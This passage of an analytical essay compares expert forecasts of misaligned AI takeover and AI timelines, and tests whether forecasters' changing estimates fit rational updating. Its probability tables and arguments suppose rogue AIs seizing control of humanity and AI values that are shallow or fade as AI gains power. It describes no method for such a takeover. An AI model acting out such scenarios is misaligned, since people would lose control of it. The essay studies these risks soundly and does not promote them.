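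|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 3–91.5% | 14% | 38% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% | 23% | 53% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 45–99.5% | 86% | 76% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% | 26% | 38% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% | 77% | 69% |

Unlike the questions on when AGI will arrive, the questions on takeover and transformative AI assume that no other catastrophe comes first. The 38% covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, not only takeover. The newsletter Future Matters concluded that about four-fifths of the group's AI risk came from takeover. Multiplying the 38% by the 81% chance of transformative AI gives 31%, and the 25% chance of takeover is about four-fifths of that. This calculation is loose because the 38% assumes AGI by 2070, while the other two figures run to 2100.

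The group's answers on takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Dropping those two extremes made little difference to the group's estimate, which is 25% without them and about 27% with them. The 25% is about twelve times the median superforecaster's estimate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but that estimate was for a different outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

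The very wide range of forecasts is weak evidence against herding. People who copy each other tend to end up with similar numbers, but Lifland said that on a few questions most forecasts were fairly close together, with one or two far out at each end. The forecasters did not have time to give their reasons, so for most of the eleven there is no way to tell whether they relied on an argument about AI or on the judgment of people they respected.

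### The gap is about danger

The five less engaged members gave takeover by 2100 a 14% chance, compared with 25% for the whole group. They also gave catastrophe a lower chance given AGI, 23% compared with 38%. But they thought transformative AI was slightly more likely to arrive this century than the whole group did. They were less confident that AGI would arrive within twenty years, but that hardly matters for the chance of takeover by 2100.

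Comparing the five with the whole group understates how much they differed from the other six, because the five are nearly half of the group. Lifland didn't publish a figure for the other six, but it can be calculated. A 25% chance is odds of 0.333, and 14% is odds of 0.163. If these are the geometric means of the odds for all eleven people and for the five, the mean for the other six is (0.333¹¹ ÷ 0.163⁵)^(1/6), or about 0.61. That is a probability of 38%, close to Lifland's own 35%.

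Dividing each group's takeover estimate by its estimate for transformative AI gives a rough chance of takeover once such AI exists, about 16% for the group of five and 50% for the group of six. So the two groups broadly agreed that transformative AI was coming this century but disagreed about how likely people were to keep control of it.

The 38% is only a rough estimate because the calculation ignores the dropped answers. Lifland trimmed the results "in each case", so the 14% is probably based on only three of the five people's answers. Nobody outside the group knows what the other two said. Depending on the dropped answers, the figure for the six could be anywhere from about 27% to 49%. There would be no gap at the bottom of that range, but that would require one of the five to have given the 91.5% and the other four to have all said about 14%. That would be a strange coincidence, so the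 gap is probably real.

Its size is much less certain. The 14% comes from the middle three of five forecasts. If one of those three had been 20% instead of 10%, and had stayed in the middle three, the result would have been about 18%.

### Were they worried before they joined?

The split suggests that much of the group's concern about AI predates Samotsvety. The six who had been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined gave much higher estimates than the other five. This could reflect selection, since people who worry about humanity's long-term future are more likely to be drawn to the movement. It could also reflect earlier absorption, if the six picked up the concern from other people in the movement. They may also have learned more, because they had probably spent longer with the arguments about AI risk.

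Lifland's history shows how hard these are to separate. He read MacAskill's earlier book *Doing Good Better* for a college class in 2018 and was excited by the idea of earning money to give away. At his first effective altruism conference, in 2019, he was struck by how much attention AI risk received, and a conversation with a critic left him hesitant about it. Over the next three years he became more convinced that the danger was real, "especially on a gut level, but also intellectually", according to a paraphrase of his account.

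He wasn't worried about AI when he joined the movement, so simple selection doesn't describe his case well. But he became worried while surrounded by people who already were, which is compatible with both learning about the risk and absorbing their views.

Earlier involvement can't fully explain the group's high estimates, because the five also gave high estimates. They gave a 23% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Under the same assumption about AGI, the tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100. Extinction is a narrower outcome, but that difference is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

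The five may have found Carlsmith's arguments convincing, or the other six may have influenced them. Several of the five became more involved in effective altruism after joining Samotsvety, so by September 2022 they were no longer outsiders. If the meetings had already raised their estimates, the original gap was wider than the survey shows. The survey was taken only once, after the meetings, so it can't settle this, though forecasts from before the first meeting would help.

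Members also chose whether to take part. When the group returned to AI in January 2023, Samotsvety (2023) warned that members who found the topic important might have been more likely to join. It added that nearly the same people had taken part both times.

Lifland's estimate was typical of the six, which is the most useful fact for judging how moving into AI affects a forecaster. Even if he had never taken a job in AI, he would still have belonged to a group of excellent forecasters who put the chance of takeover at around one in three.

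### Later forecasts

Samotsvety doesn't seem to have asked the takeover question again. In May 2026, the list of posts on its website included only two later forecasts about AI, and neither repeated the question.

The January 2023 forecast covered only when AGI would arrive. Eight members gave an average probability of 31% by 2030 and 81% by 2100, and their median years averaged 2041. The 2022 figure for 2100 was 73%, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the definition of AGI changed. The new definition was a system that could pass a Turing test in which judges try hard to tell it from a well-informed person with access to experts. The group also reported a plain average this time, though the geometric mean of the odds gives almost the same result.

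The members said their timelines had shortened partly because they had spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems and had seen other people build new applications on them. The group had also moved towards thinking through AI progress year by year, though some members still gave weight to sceptical estimates based on general statistical rules. Their timelines shortened even though they had discussed how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments that reached them, a problem Lifland had been aware of in 2021.

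In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024) published forecasts for a range of disasters. Seven members took part, four of whom had also answered in 2022. They estimated the chance that each disaster would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. For AI, the six answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, which combined to about 10%. The combined estimates were 23% for war and 22% for natural pandemics.

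The members approached the question differently in their comments. One gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and a 20% chance if it didn't. Together, these give 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, which matches the highest answer. Another said they swung between 0.2% and 20% and joked about taking the geometric mean, which would be 2%. Someone replying to the forum copy, *how likely are various precursors of existential risk*, called the exercise "pretty casual".

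The drop from 25% to 10% doesn't mean that the group had become less worried, because the 2024 forecast covered a different outcome over ten years instead of 78. An AI-powered war that humanity survived would count only in the 2024 forecast, and a takeover that killed few people would count only in the 2022 one.

The January 2023 forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by late 2034, and the 2022 survey implies about a 31% chance of takeover once such AI exists. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 12%, close to the 2024 answer, so there is no clear sign that the members' view of the danger had changed.

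## How did other top forecasters' estimates change after similar moves?

Nuño Sempere forecast on the same winning INFER team as Lifland and knew the same arguments about AI. In January 2023, four months after Lifland published his 35% estimate, Sempere estimated about 10%. Neither he nor the other forecasters who made similar moves left a log like Lifland's, so the record of each one's estimates is mostly one good set of numbers and a few later clues.

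### Why Sempere settled on 10%

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) explained why very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, made him uneasy. He estimated about a 40% chance of Carlsmith's first step, that advanced power-seeking AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070, and "somewhere around 10% for doom". He seems to have meant an existential catastrophe by 2070, though he didn't define doom or repeat the deadline.

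On that reading, Sempere put the chance of catastrophe at 25% if such systems become feasible (0.10 ÷ 0.40). For the same deadline, Lifland gave 30% for catastrophe and 65% for feasibility, which implies 46%. Carlsmith's original answers imply 8%. So Sempere disagreed with Lifland about both the timing and the danger. If he had accepted Lifland's 65% and kept his own 25%, his estimate of catastrophe would have risen from 10% to 16%, about a third of the way to Lifland's 30%.

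Sempere was a sceptic only by the standards of people who work on AI risk. His 10% estimate was close to the one Carlsmith had moved to by then. It was also far above the median superforecaster's 0.38% for extinction by 2100, even allowing for extinction being a narrower outcome than the one Sempere estimated.

Some of Sempere's reasons were about the technology. Many of the arguments he had absorbed began with people imagining AI very unlike today's, such as an ideal reasoner that weighs every possible explanation of what it observes, or a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that could rewrite its own rules. It is natural to expect a machine like that to have alien values, improve itself and hide its plans until it can win. Developers now build AI by training neural networks on large amounts of data, and he wasn't sure which of the old worries still applied. In his view, the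 thought experiments were a good way to come up with things that could go wrong, but didn't show that any of them would.

He also accepted that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be very dangerous and that continued progress would eventually produce one. He doubted that people could infer much from this about any particular system in the next few decades, because the same dangers might first appear in weaker and more manageable forms. He thought AGI might also resemble the industrial revolution or electricity, which changed a great deal but didn't prevent people from adapting.

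Sempere and Lifland disagreed mainly about how likely an AI disaster is to end in humanity's permanent loss of power. Lifland had put the chance at 80% for a trillion-dollar disaster. Sempere wanted forecasters to treat a great catastrophe and human extinction as separate steps, each with its own probability. If milder warning signs appear before dangerous AI does serious harm, 80% is too high.

Nate Soares had argued that splitting a risk into steps, as Carlsmith did, biases the answer downwards. Six steps at 70% each multiply to 12%, so a forecaster whose estimates are slightly too low at every step ends up with a total that is far too low. Sempere agreed that this could explain a low total, but he thought the total could also be low because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong. He wanted to put some probability on each explanation. He felt that people in his social circle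 expected him simply to accept Soares's argument.

Sempere's broadest objection was to long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts. He used the land value tax as an example of how a seemingly airtight argument can fail. Economists argue that the tax doesn't distort anyone's decisions, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. But somebody has to estimate what the land is worth without its buildings, and errors in that estimate can distort decisions after all. He expected problems of this kind to be severe in forecasts ten or thirty years ahead.

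He suggested several ways for Samotsvety to allow for this. One was to estimate the chance, q, that a model's concepts are sound and the risk, r, if they aren't. If the model's answer is p, the overall estimate is then q × p + (1 − q) × r. For example, taking Lifland's 35% as p, 50% as q and 2% as r gives 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 18.5%. Forecasters have to choose q and r themselves, and one who thought the model had missed some dangers could choose an r above 35%.

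### Distrust of the arguments' origins

Sempere also argued that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing arguments that AGI was dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into looking for arguments against. He quoted an informal discussion in which a Samotsvety member compared this to Christian apologetics, where there are many more full-time apologists than full-time opponents, so even a fair-minded reader will find that the apologists have an answer to every objection.

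The same Samotsvety member pointed out that people who hear the case for AI risk and think it is nonsense usually go off to do something else, and nobody pays them to spend five years writing the best version of their objection. Lifland had worried in 2021 that the field selected people with short timelines, while this member was describing a selection in which arguments get fully developed. That could mislead even a forecaster with no prior leaning who never adjusted to anyone's opinion.

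But the argument doesn't show which side is right. The member acknowledged that it would apply equally well to a correct but still unpopular scientific theory. Other team members offered counterarguments, but Sempere still thought the point "packs a whole lot of punch".

People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, which Sempere took as a sign of social pressure. He also lowered his estimate partly because of his experience at ESPR, a rationality camp for young people, though he didn't expect others to make the same adjustment. He thought that isolating participants from their normal lives made them readier to accept strange ideas, true or not. An instructor told him that the camp had separated from its parent organisation after 2019 and had been trying to reduce these problems.

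Lifland raised his estimate somewhat after finding that his teammates took the risk seriously, and Sempere lowered his somewhat because he distrusted some of the people who took it seriously. Both adjustments can be reasonable, but they don't reflect learning about AI, since manipulative people could still be right about it. Neither forecaster said how many percentage points he moved for this reason, so it is impossible to subtract the social part of each change and compare the rest.

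Sempere thought that a probability of 70% or 80% or more for an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes was "probably just incorrect". At least one person in Samotsvety's survey had put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 91.5%. Sempere had also recently met someone who put the chance of doom by 2070 at 96% and had done badly on a calibration tool, which tests whether things a person calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

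He recognised that he might have talked himself into a position where no argument about AI could change his mind. One remedy he proposed was to make predictions about AI's progress and see which ways of thinking led to the most accurate ones.

### From scepticism to Sentinel

Sempere founded Sentinel, which watches for wars and pandemics as well as AI risks, some time after May 2023. Its broad focus matched his existing views. He had written that, compared with people who were more worried about AI, he was slightly more concerned about other risks and unknown ones. He also preferred measures that would help in many kinds of disaster, such as bunkers. His move also reflects selection, which in his case led a top forecaster with a lower estimate away from specialised AI work.

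His own timeline in January 2023 was long. He gave a 40% chance of power-seeking AI by 2070, which puts his median after 2070, while the eight Samotsvety members who forecast AGI that month had medians averaging 2041. The milestones differ, but that probably does not explain the whole gap of about thirty years.

By spring 2026, Sentinel's forecasters expected AI "much better than the best human at every cognitive task" around 2031, assuming that no government or company slowed AI down and no catastrophe intervened. The newsletter first printed 2039 by mistake. When a reader asked about the correction, Sentinel listed the five medians behind the 2031 figure as 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Their average is about 2036, five years later than the median used for the headline date. The earliest date by which any forecaster gave such AI a 10% chance was October 2027, and the latest date given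 for a 90% chance was "never".

Sentinel's date had moved to about 2028 by November, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the news site Defense One on how soon superintelligence might arrive. None of the five medians listed in spring was earlier than 2030. If the same five people answered both times, at least three of them must have moved to 2028 or earlier, so a single forecaster can't account for the change.

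Sentinel's two dates don't show whether its estimate of the danger changed. The spring forecast deliberately excluded catastrophes, and a date for superhuman AI doesn't indicate whether people will keep control of it. Sentinel also listed the medians without names, so none can be attributed to Sempere.

He doesn't seem to have published a new probability of doom since 2023, when his estimate was 10%. If he became certain that power-seeking AI would be feasible well before 2070, and still gave a 25% chance of catastrophe once it was, his estimate would rise to 25%. To reach Lifland's 35% for takeover, he would also have to think that AI was more dangerous than he did in 2023.

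### Peter Wildeford's figures from 2023

Wildeford gave unusually detailed estimates in 2023 while answering readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was then co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities and described forecasting as a serious hobby that people paid him to do. He gave these answers around the time he moved into AI policy, possibly slightly before.

Wildeford disliked the term AGI because he couldn't tell what would count as reaching it. In *Re existential security, what are your AGI timelines* (2023), he instead forecast "minimal menace" AI, the researcher Caroline Jeanmaire's term for AI that could cause an existential catastrophe on its own. He gave a 5% chance that it would arrive before 2035, 20% before 2041, 50% before 2054 and 80% before 2400. These figures allowed for wars, for policies that delay AI and for humanity dying out first. Sentinel's dates assume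 that none of these happens, which explains part of the difference between 2054 and 2031.

In another answer he divided up the possible states of the world at the end of 2100.

| State of the world at the end of 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Broadly like today, with no explosive growth and no existential disaster | 73% |
| A rogue AI in control, with people still alive | 9% |
| Good for humans, but with some other moral disaster, such as widespread abuse of digital minds | 6% |
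| Aligned AI and a really great future | 5% |
| A dictatorship that someone set up by misusing AI | 4% |
| Everyone dead because of a rogue AI | 1% |
| Everyone dead for another reason | 2% |

Wildeford's estimate for AI takeover by 2100 is 10%, the sum of the two rogue-AI rows. This is lower than Lifland's 35%, Samotsvety's 25%, and the 14% from the five Samotsvety members who had been less involved in effective altruism. Adding the AI dictatorship brings the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI to at least 14%, or to 20% if the moral disasters also cost humanity most of its future value.

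Wildeford's 1% for extinction by rogue AI is much closer to the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. His estimate of the risk from AI is 1% or 20%, depending on which rows you count. He thought that a rogue AI in control would usually leave people alive, at least until 2100. One reader was puzzled by this and asked what the survivors would be doing. The reader suggested that killing everyone might take decades, that people might keep some economic role because AI had hit a ceiling, or that the AI might store digital copies of some people, which the reader would still count as more or less an existential catastrophe.

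Wildeford also estimated that if minimal-menace AI arrived by the end of 2070, there would be a 28% chance of an existential catastrophe attributable to it within the following century. This fits his other estimates reasonably well, since he gave slightly more than a 50% chance that such AI would arrive by then, which implies a risk of about 14%. The 28% is also close to the 25% that Sempere's figures imply, so the two largely agreed on how dangerous advanced AI would be once it existed.

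His figures also show that he didn't expect this kind of AI to transform the world automatically. He gave a 50% chance of its arriving before 2054 and a 73% chance that the world in 2100 would look broadly like today's. Those add up to 123%, so they imply at least a 23% chance that AI capable of ending civilisation arrives before 2054 and the world still looks broadly the same in 2100. Lifland, by contrast, thought that if developers deployed one misaligned system they would probably deploy many.

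Wildeford called the risk figures "very tentative" and wasn't sure how seriously people should take forecasts more than 75 years ahead. He said he based his timeline on trends in computing power and algorithms, but he didn't show a calculation for the timeline or the risk figures. Without his reasons from 2023, it would be hard to say what had changed his mind even if he published a new table.

He moved his AGI dates later during 2025, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did. This doesn't settle whether he had simply absorbed the alarm of the AI policy world, because some of the best-known forecasters in that world were also moving their dates later. He could have been responding to the same evidence or to them. His 2025 dates were for AGI and his 2023 median was for minimal-menace AI, so the change within 2025 doesn't show whether he now expects dangerous AI before or after 2054.

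No later takeover estimate from Wildeford is available to compare with his 10%. His current job, at an organization that prepares for superintelligence, doesn't imply that his estimate has risen, because a 10% chance of AI taking over the world is plenty of reason to take such a job.

### Ege Erdil expects a slower transition

Erdil worked full-time on AI for years, alongside people who study its progress, and remained unconvinced that it would soon take over. He was a researcher at Epoch AI and then co-founded Mechanize, a San Francisco company that trains AI agents to write software. When he made that move, he was publicly saying that the full automation of work was decades away.

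In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Google was in talks over a deal for Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. The deal went through by mid-September, and Erdil is now a researcher at Google DeepMind.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a November podcast with Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

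They disagreed most about what researchers call a software-only singularity. In this scenario, developers have a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI finds ways to get more out of the same chips, which produces still better AI, and the cycle repeats. If each round makes the next one easy enough, the process could continue through many orders of magnitude and fit about ten years of progress into six months. If good ideas become harder to find faster than AI improves, the process dies out. Erdil told Patel that the evidence wasn't strong enough for high confidence in the first outcome, which he put at 10–20% over the next three years.

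Kokotajlo thought that AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably speed up a lot. He expected today's weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data AI needs to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

The shape of Erdil's forecast follows from his doubts about the cycle. He gives about 20% to the two years before 2029 and roughly another 30% to the eleven years after that, or less than three percentage points a year. The comparison is rough because the milestones aren't identical, but it fits the view that any explosion will come soon, and that otherwise AI will have to take over the economy's work gradually.

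An earlier Epoch AI podcast with Erdil covered several reasons this might be slow. One was Moravec's paradox, that things people find easy are often the hardest for machines. AI had become good at difficult reasoning but still struggled with common sense and acting independently. Other reasons were the shortage of data for training AI agents and the difficulty of transferring skills from one setting to another. The participants also discussed whether AI would transform the economy mainly through superhuman researchers or mainly by automating ordinary tasks, in which case superhuman researchers alone wouldn't be enough.

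Erdil's dates seem to have moved earlier. In 2025 he was talking about decades, but in November 2026 a median of 2040 was about 14 years away. The size of the change isn't known without an earlier median for the same milestone.

Erdil's near-term forecast would once have looked extreme. In September 2022, Lifland gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving before 2030 and already put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 50%. In 2026 Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, gave about twice that probability to AI better than any human expert arriving before 2029. He was still no more alarmed than Lifland had been in 2022, which suggests that short timelines alone are not enough to produce alarm.

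He wasn't, partly because the two men also disagreed about how AI would behave. Patel said another key disagreement was over how well future AIs would treat people once the AIs greatly outnumbered and outthought them, and how much it matters that current systems mostly seem nice. Someone who thinks this niceness will probably last can accept a fairly high chance of superintelligence by 2029 and still expect humanity to be fine, while someone who thinks it is shallow, or will fade as AI gains power, will worry even if they don't expect superintelligence until 2040.

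Patel said Kokotajlo expected AI to kill everyone within a few years, and Kokotajlo corrected him. He said that misaligned AIs will probably be in control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Patel introduced Erdil as someone who thought AI would not kill everyone in that time, but gave no probability. Erdil doesn't seem to have published a probability of takeover by any date, so his forecast can't be compared numerically with Lifland's 35% or Wildeford's 10%.

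Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought society needed a serious plan even if the chance of an explosion was only 20%. They also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it might later need a treaty. But Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development.

### Tamay Besiroglu moved the other way

Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize with Erdil. While most prominent AI forecasters were moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, he moved his later, so joining the field evidently doesn't push everyone's timeline in the same direction. Colleagues such as Erdil may still have influenced him, since those who expect slow progress can sway a forecaster as easily as those who expect fast progress.

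He has worked at Google DeepMind since August, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the completed deal. He changed his dates before taking that job, so DeepMind can't have caused the change.

Erdil, Besiroglu and their co-founder Matthew Barnett also wrote an essay against the claim that current trends in AI will probably lead to a misaligned superintelligence and human extinction. They focused mainly on Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument, and objected mainly that it can't be tested. If its supporters can reconcile any behaviour by today's AI with future doom, then good behaviour will never count as evidence against it.

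This is a fair demand to make of anyone who claims to have learned from evidence, and it also applies to Lifland's 35%. But being hard to test doesn't make a claim improbable, and the forecast that advanced AI will stay friendly is also hard to test before the AI exists. The complaint is a reason to distrust a probability of 95%, but it doesn't by itself justify a probability of 1%.

Critics of the essay replied that Yudkowsky and Soares don't speak for everyone who worries about AI. Carlsmith, for example, originally reached an estimate of 5% through a six-step argument that allows for a good chance that developers will find safe systems easy enough to build. Successfully rebutting the claim that doom is nearly certain would barely change an estimate like Sempere's 10% or Wildeford's.

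### Directions of change

Tolga Bilge, a Samotsvety forecaster, may have made a similar move. He now writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (August 2026), Bilge and Andrea Miotti criticised OpenAI over reports that it had dismantled the team that assesses whether its models are too dangerous. He is clearly worried, but the table leaves him out because there aren't two dated estimates from him to compare.

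| Forecaster | AI-related work | Change in risk estimate | Change in timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | AI Futures Project, early 2024 | Up slightly in the winter before the job; no comparable figure since | Much earlier overall, with reversals |
| Nuño Sempere | Sentinel, after May 2023 | Unknown; about 10% in January 2023, apparently by 2070 | Unknown for him; Sentinel's group date moved from 2031 to about 2028 |
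| Peter Wildeford | AI policy, about September 2023 | Unknown; 10% for takeover by 2100 in 2023 | Later during 2025; overall change since 2023 unknown |
| Ege Erdil | Epoch AI, Mechanize, then Google DeepMind | Unknown; no probability, but argues against likely doom | Apparently earlier, from "decades" to 2040 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize, then Google DeepMind | Unknown; no probability, but argues against likely doom | Later in 2023 and 2024 |

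None of the five has published estimates of the same AI risk from both before and after the move. Some of them may have become much more worried after taking jobs in AI, as the popular story goes, but these records contain no documented case of it. They do include changes in timelines, some toward earlier dates and some toward later ones.

These five people are a tiny, non-random sample. Only Lifland and Wildeford fit the definition of a mover reasonably well, and neither Erdil nor Besiroglu has a documented rank in general forecasting tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu are included because they are known for disagreeing, and Lifland is well known partly because he helped write a frightening scenario. A forecaster who took an AI job, kept the same middling estimate and never wrote about it would be missing from the table.

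## How far should estimates move if only evidence moves them?

The documented changes in the movers' risk estimates are small, but in the popular story a sceptical forecaster starts at perhaps 5%, moves into AI forecasting and ends at 35%. We can judge how suspicious such a rise would be without knowing who is right about AI, because probability theory limits how often a forecaster who responds only to evidence can expect to change their mind by a given amount on any subject.

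### Foreseeable rises

Yudkowsky set out the basic rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. If the average were higher, they would already have a reason to raise their estimate. Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule is a witch trial in which the accusers took fleeing as proof of the woman's guilt, but if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. Since they would have counted either result against her, neither was evidence.

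Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in a May 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that people, himself included, became much more worried whenever a better model came out, even when they had expected models to improve. He imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, would be "scary smart", and who would put the chance of doom at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Their estimate should already be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. If they say 10% now and jump to 50% when GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they have made a mistake, because they already thought that was likely.

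The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who expects that a year working among AI safety researchers will raise their estimate. They should raise it now if they think the year would teach them something true, but if they think it would distort their judgment, they should leave the estimate alone and plan to distrust the later number. Carlsmith compares this kind of distortion to a fear of flying. A nervous passenger who knows that a crash will feel more likely once they are on board shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk in advance. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but he says that whether to do so is a judgment call.

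The rule restricts the average change, but the direction can still be predictable. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result should expect to go up to 100%. The small chance of a fall to zero balances the large chance of a small rise. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argued that it is often rational for a forecast to creep from 60% to 63%, 69% and 72%, though some people treat this as a sign of poor reasoning.

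A forecaster who thinks disaster is unlikely can still expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace about a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passenger therefore thinks there is an 80% chance that they will pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign and raise their estimate to 10%.

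Lifland's 2022 estimates have the same structure. He thought it 80% likely that the advanced systems in Carlsmith's first step would be feasible. If he learned only that they were, his risk estimate should rise from 35% to 44%, and he should have expected that rise. A rise to 60% would have required surprising evidence about how dangerous those systems would be.

### Carlsmith changes his mind

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith gave a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He isn't a ranked forecaster, but he is one of the few people with two dated estimates for the same outcome and deadline.

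Shorter timelines can't account for the whole rise, because certainty that the technology would be feasible by 2070 would have raised his estimate only to about 8%. He must also have come to think the technology was more dangerous.

Carlsmith explained that his 5% estimate implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if developers built sufficiently advanced AI agents by 2070. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared", and he noticed that these two beliefs conflicted. Imagined fear is a weak basis for an estimate, but a new employer can't explain the change, because he had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since 2019.

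By his own rule, he should have given less than a 50% chance in 2021 to his estimate ever more than doubling. He wasn't sure he had seen enough worrying evidence since then to justify the rise, and thought he might have been wrong before. In that case, he wrote, it was best to "just say oops". People don't have a full set of probabilities for what they will think later. Someone pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and, a moment later, one in 10^40. Their estimate has risen ten-billionfold without any evidence, only because they hadn't thought about the first number. A forecaster who keeps a new estimate close to a careless old one for the sake of consistency preserves the error.

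In November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no deadline, and "double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%, so it isn't clear whether his estimate has risen since 2022. But he said that working through the most promising safety plan in detail had made him more pessimistic.

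### How unusual is a rise from 5% to 35%?

The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose a forecaster's estimate is p, and r is the chance that it will ever reach some higher number q. If we freeze the estimate when it first reaches q, it will end up at least q in a fraction r of possible futures and at least zero in the rest, so its average is at least r × q. Under the rule, that average must equal p, so r can't be more than p/q.

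For a rise from 5% to 35%, the limit is 5/35, or one in seven. The table applies the same formula to other changes. For the fall in the last row, it uses the probability that the catastrophe doesn't happen, which rises from 65% to 95%.

| Change in estimate | Highest chance of it for a consistent forecaster |
|---|---|
| 30% to 40% (Lifland, 2022–23, taking the top of his later range) | 75% |
| 5% to more than 10% (Carlsmith, 2021–22) | Below 50% |
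| 5% to 35% (hypothetical) | 14% |
| 0.38% to 35% (hypothetical) | 1.1% |
| 35% down to 5% (hypothetical) | 68% |

A one-in-seven event is unusual, but it doesn't prove bias. Researchers often call a result significant if it had less than a 5% chance of happening by luck, and a single rise to 35% would meet that standard only if it started at 1.75% or lower. A forecaster who went from 0.38% to 35% for the same outcome would need extraordinary evidence or have to admit that the first number was badly wrong, but Lifland's documented rise is unremarkable.

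These are upper limits. The chance of going from 5% to 35% is one in seven only if every forecaster who doesn't reach 35% ends up at zero. Otherwise it is lower.

### What hiring does to the record

If 100 unbiased forecasters all start at 5% and look into AI separately, each finding different evidence, at most about 14 of them would be expected to reach 35%. If 14 did, the other 86 would end up at about zero, and the average would still be 5%.

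Suppose that AI organisations hire only the 14. Every recruit can truthfully say that they began as a sceptic, studied the question and became seven times as worried. A journalist who interviewed only these recruits would miss the 86 equally able people whose evidence pointed the other way, and might wrongly conclude that the field makes people pessimistic or that anyone who looks closely becomes alarmed.

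We can check for this by looking at how recruits' estimates change after they are hired. Choosing people whose estimates have already risen doesn't make those estimates rise further, so the later changes of unbiased recruits should average zero. If the estimates of a large number of recruits kept rising after they took the job, hiring alone couldn't explain it. But this comparison requires estimates of the same risk from several dates after the move, and none of the five forecasters who took AI-related jobs has published them.

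The example also assumes that each person sees separate evidence. If all 100 read the same report, the expected number reaching 35% is still at most 14, but they might all reach it one time in seven and none of them the rest of the time. In that case, all 100 rising together would be no more surprising than one person rising.

### A test that uses every change

Most forecasters change their estimates in small steps, and the p/q limit is a crude way to judge these. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that adds the steps together. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing their estimate should, on average, be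 getting closer to 0% or 100%.

A forecaster who starts at 5%, and will either rise to 35% or fall to zero, shows how this works.

| | Rise to 35% | Fall to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| Movement | 0.30² = 0.09 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| Uncertainty before | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Uncertainty after | 0.2275 | 0 |
| Fall in uncertainty | −0.18 | 0.0475 |
| Movement minus fall in uncertainty | 0.27 | −0.045 |

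The bottom row is the excess movement, which averages 0.27 × 1/7 − 0.045 × 6/7 = 0, as it should. For any single change from p to a new estimate p′, the excess simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′), which averages zero whenever the average of p′ is p. The formula also shows that the test detects drift towards 50%, since excess movement is positive for anyone who rises from 5% and negative for anyone who falls from it.

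Selective hiring can therefore distort the test as well. Each of the 14 recruits has an excess of 0.27, so as a group they would look badly biased. The average would return to zero only if the test also included the records of the people who weren't hired.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers forecasting 291 geopolitical events and found that their estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The tendency was fairly stable within individuals. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

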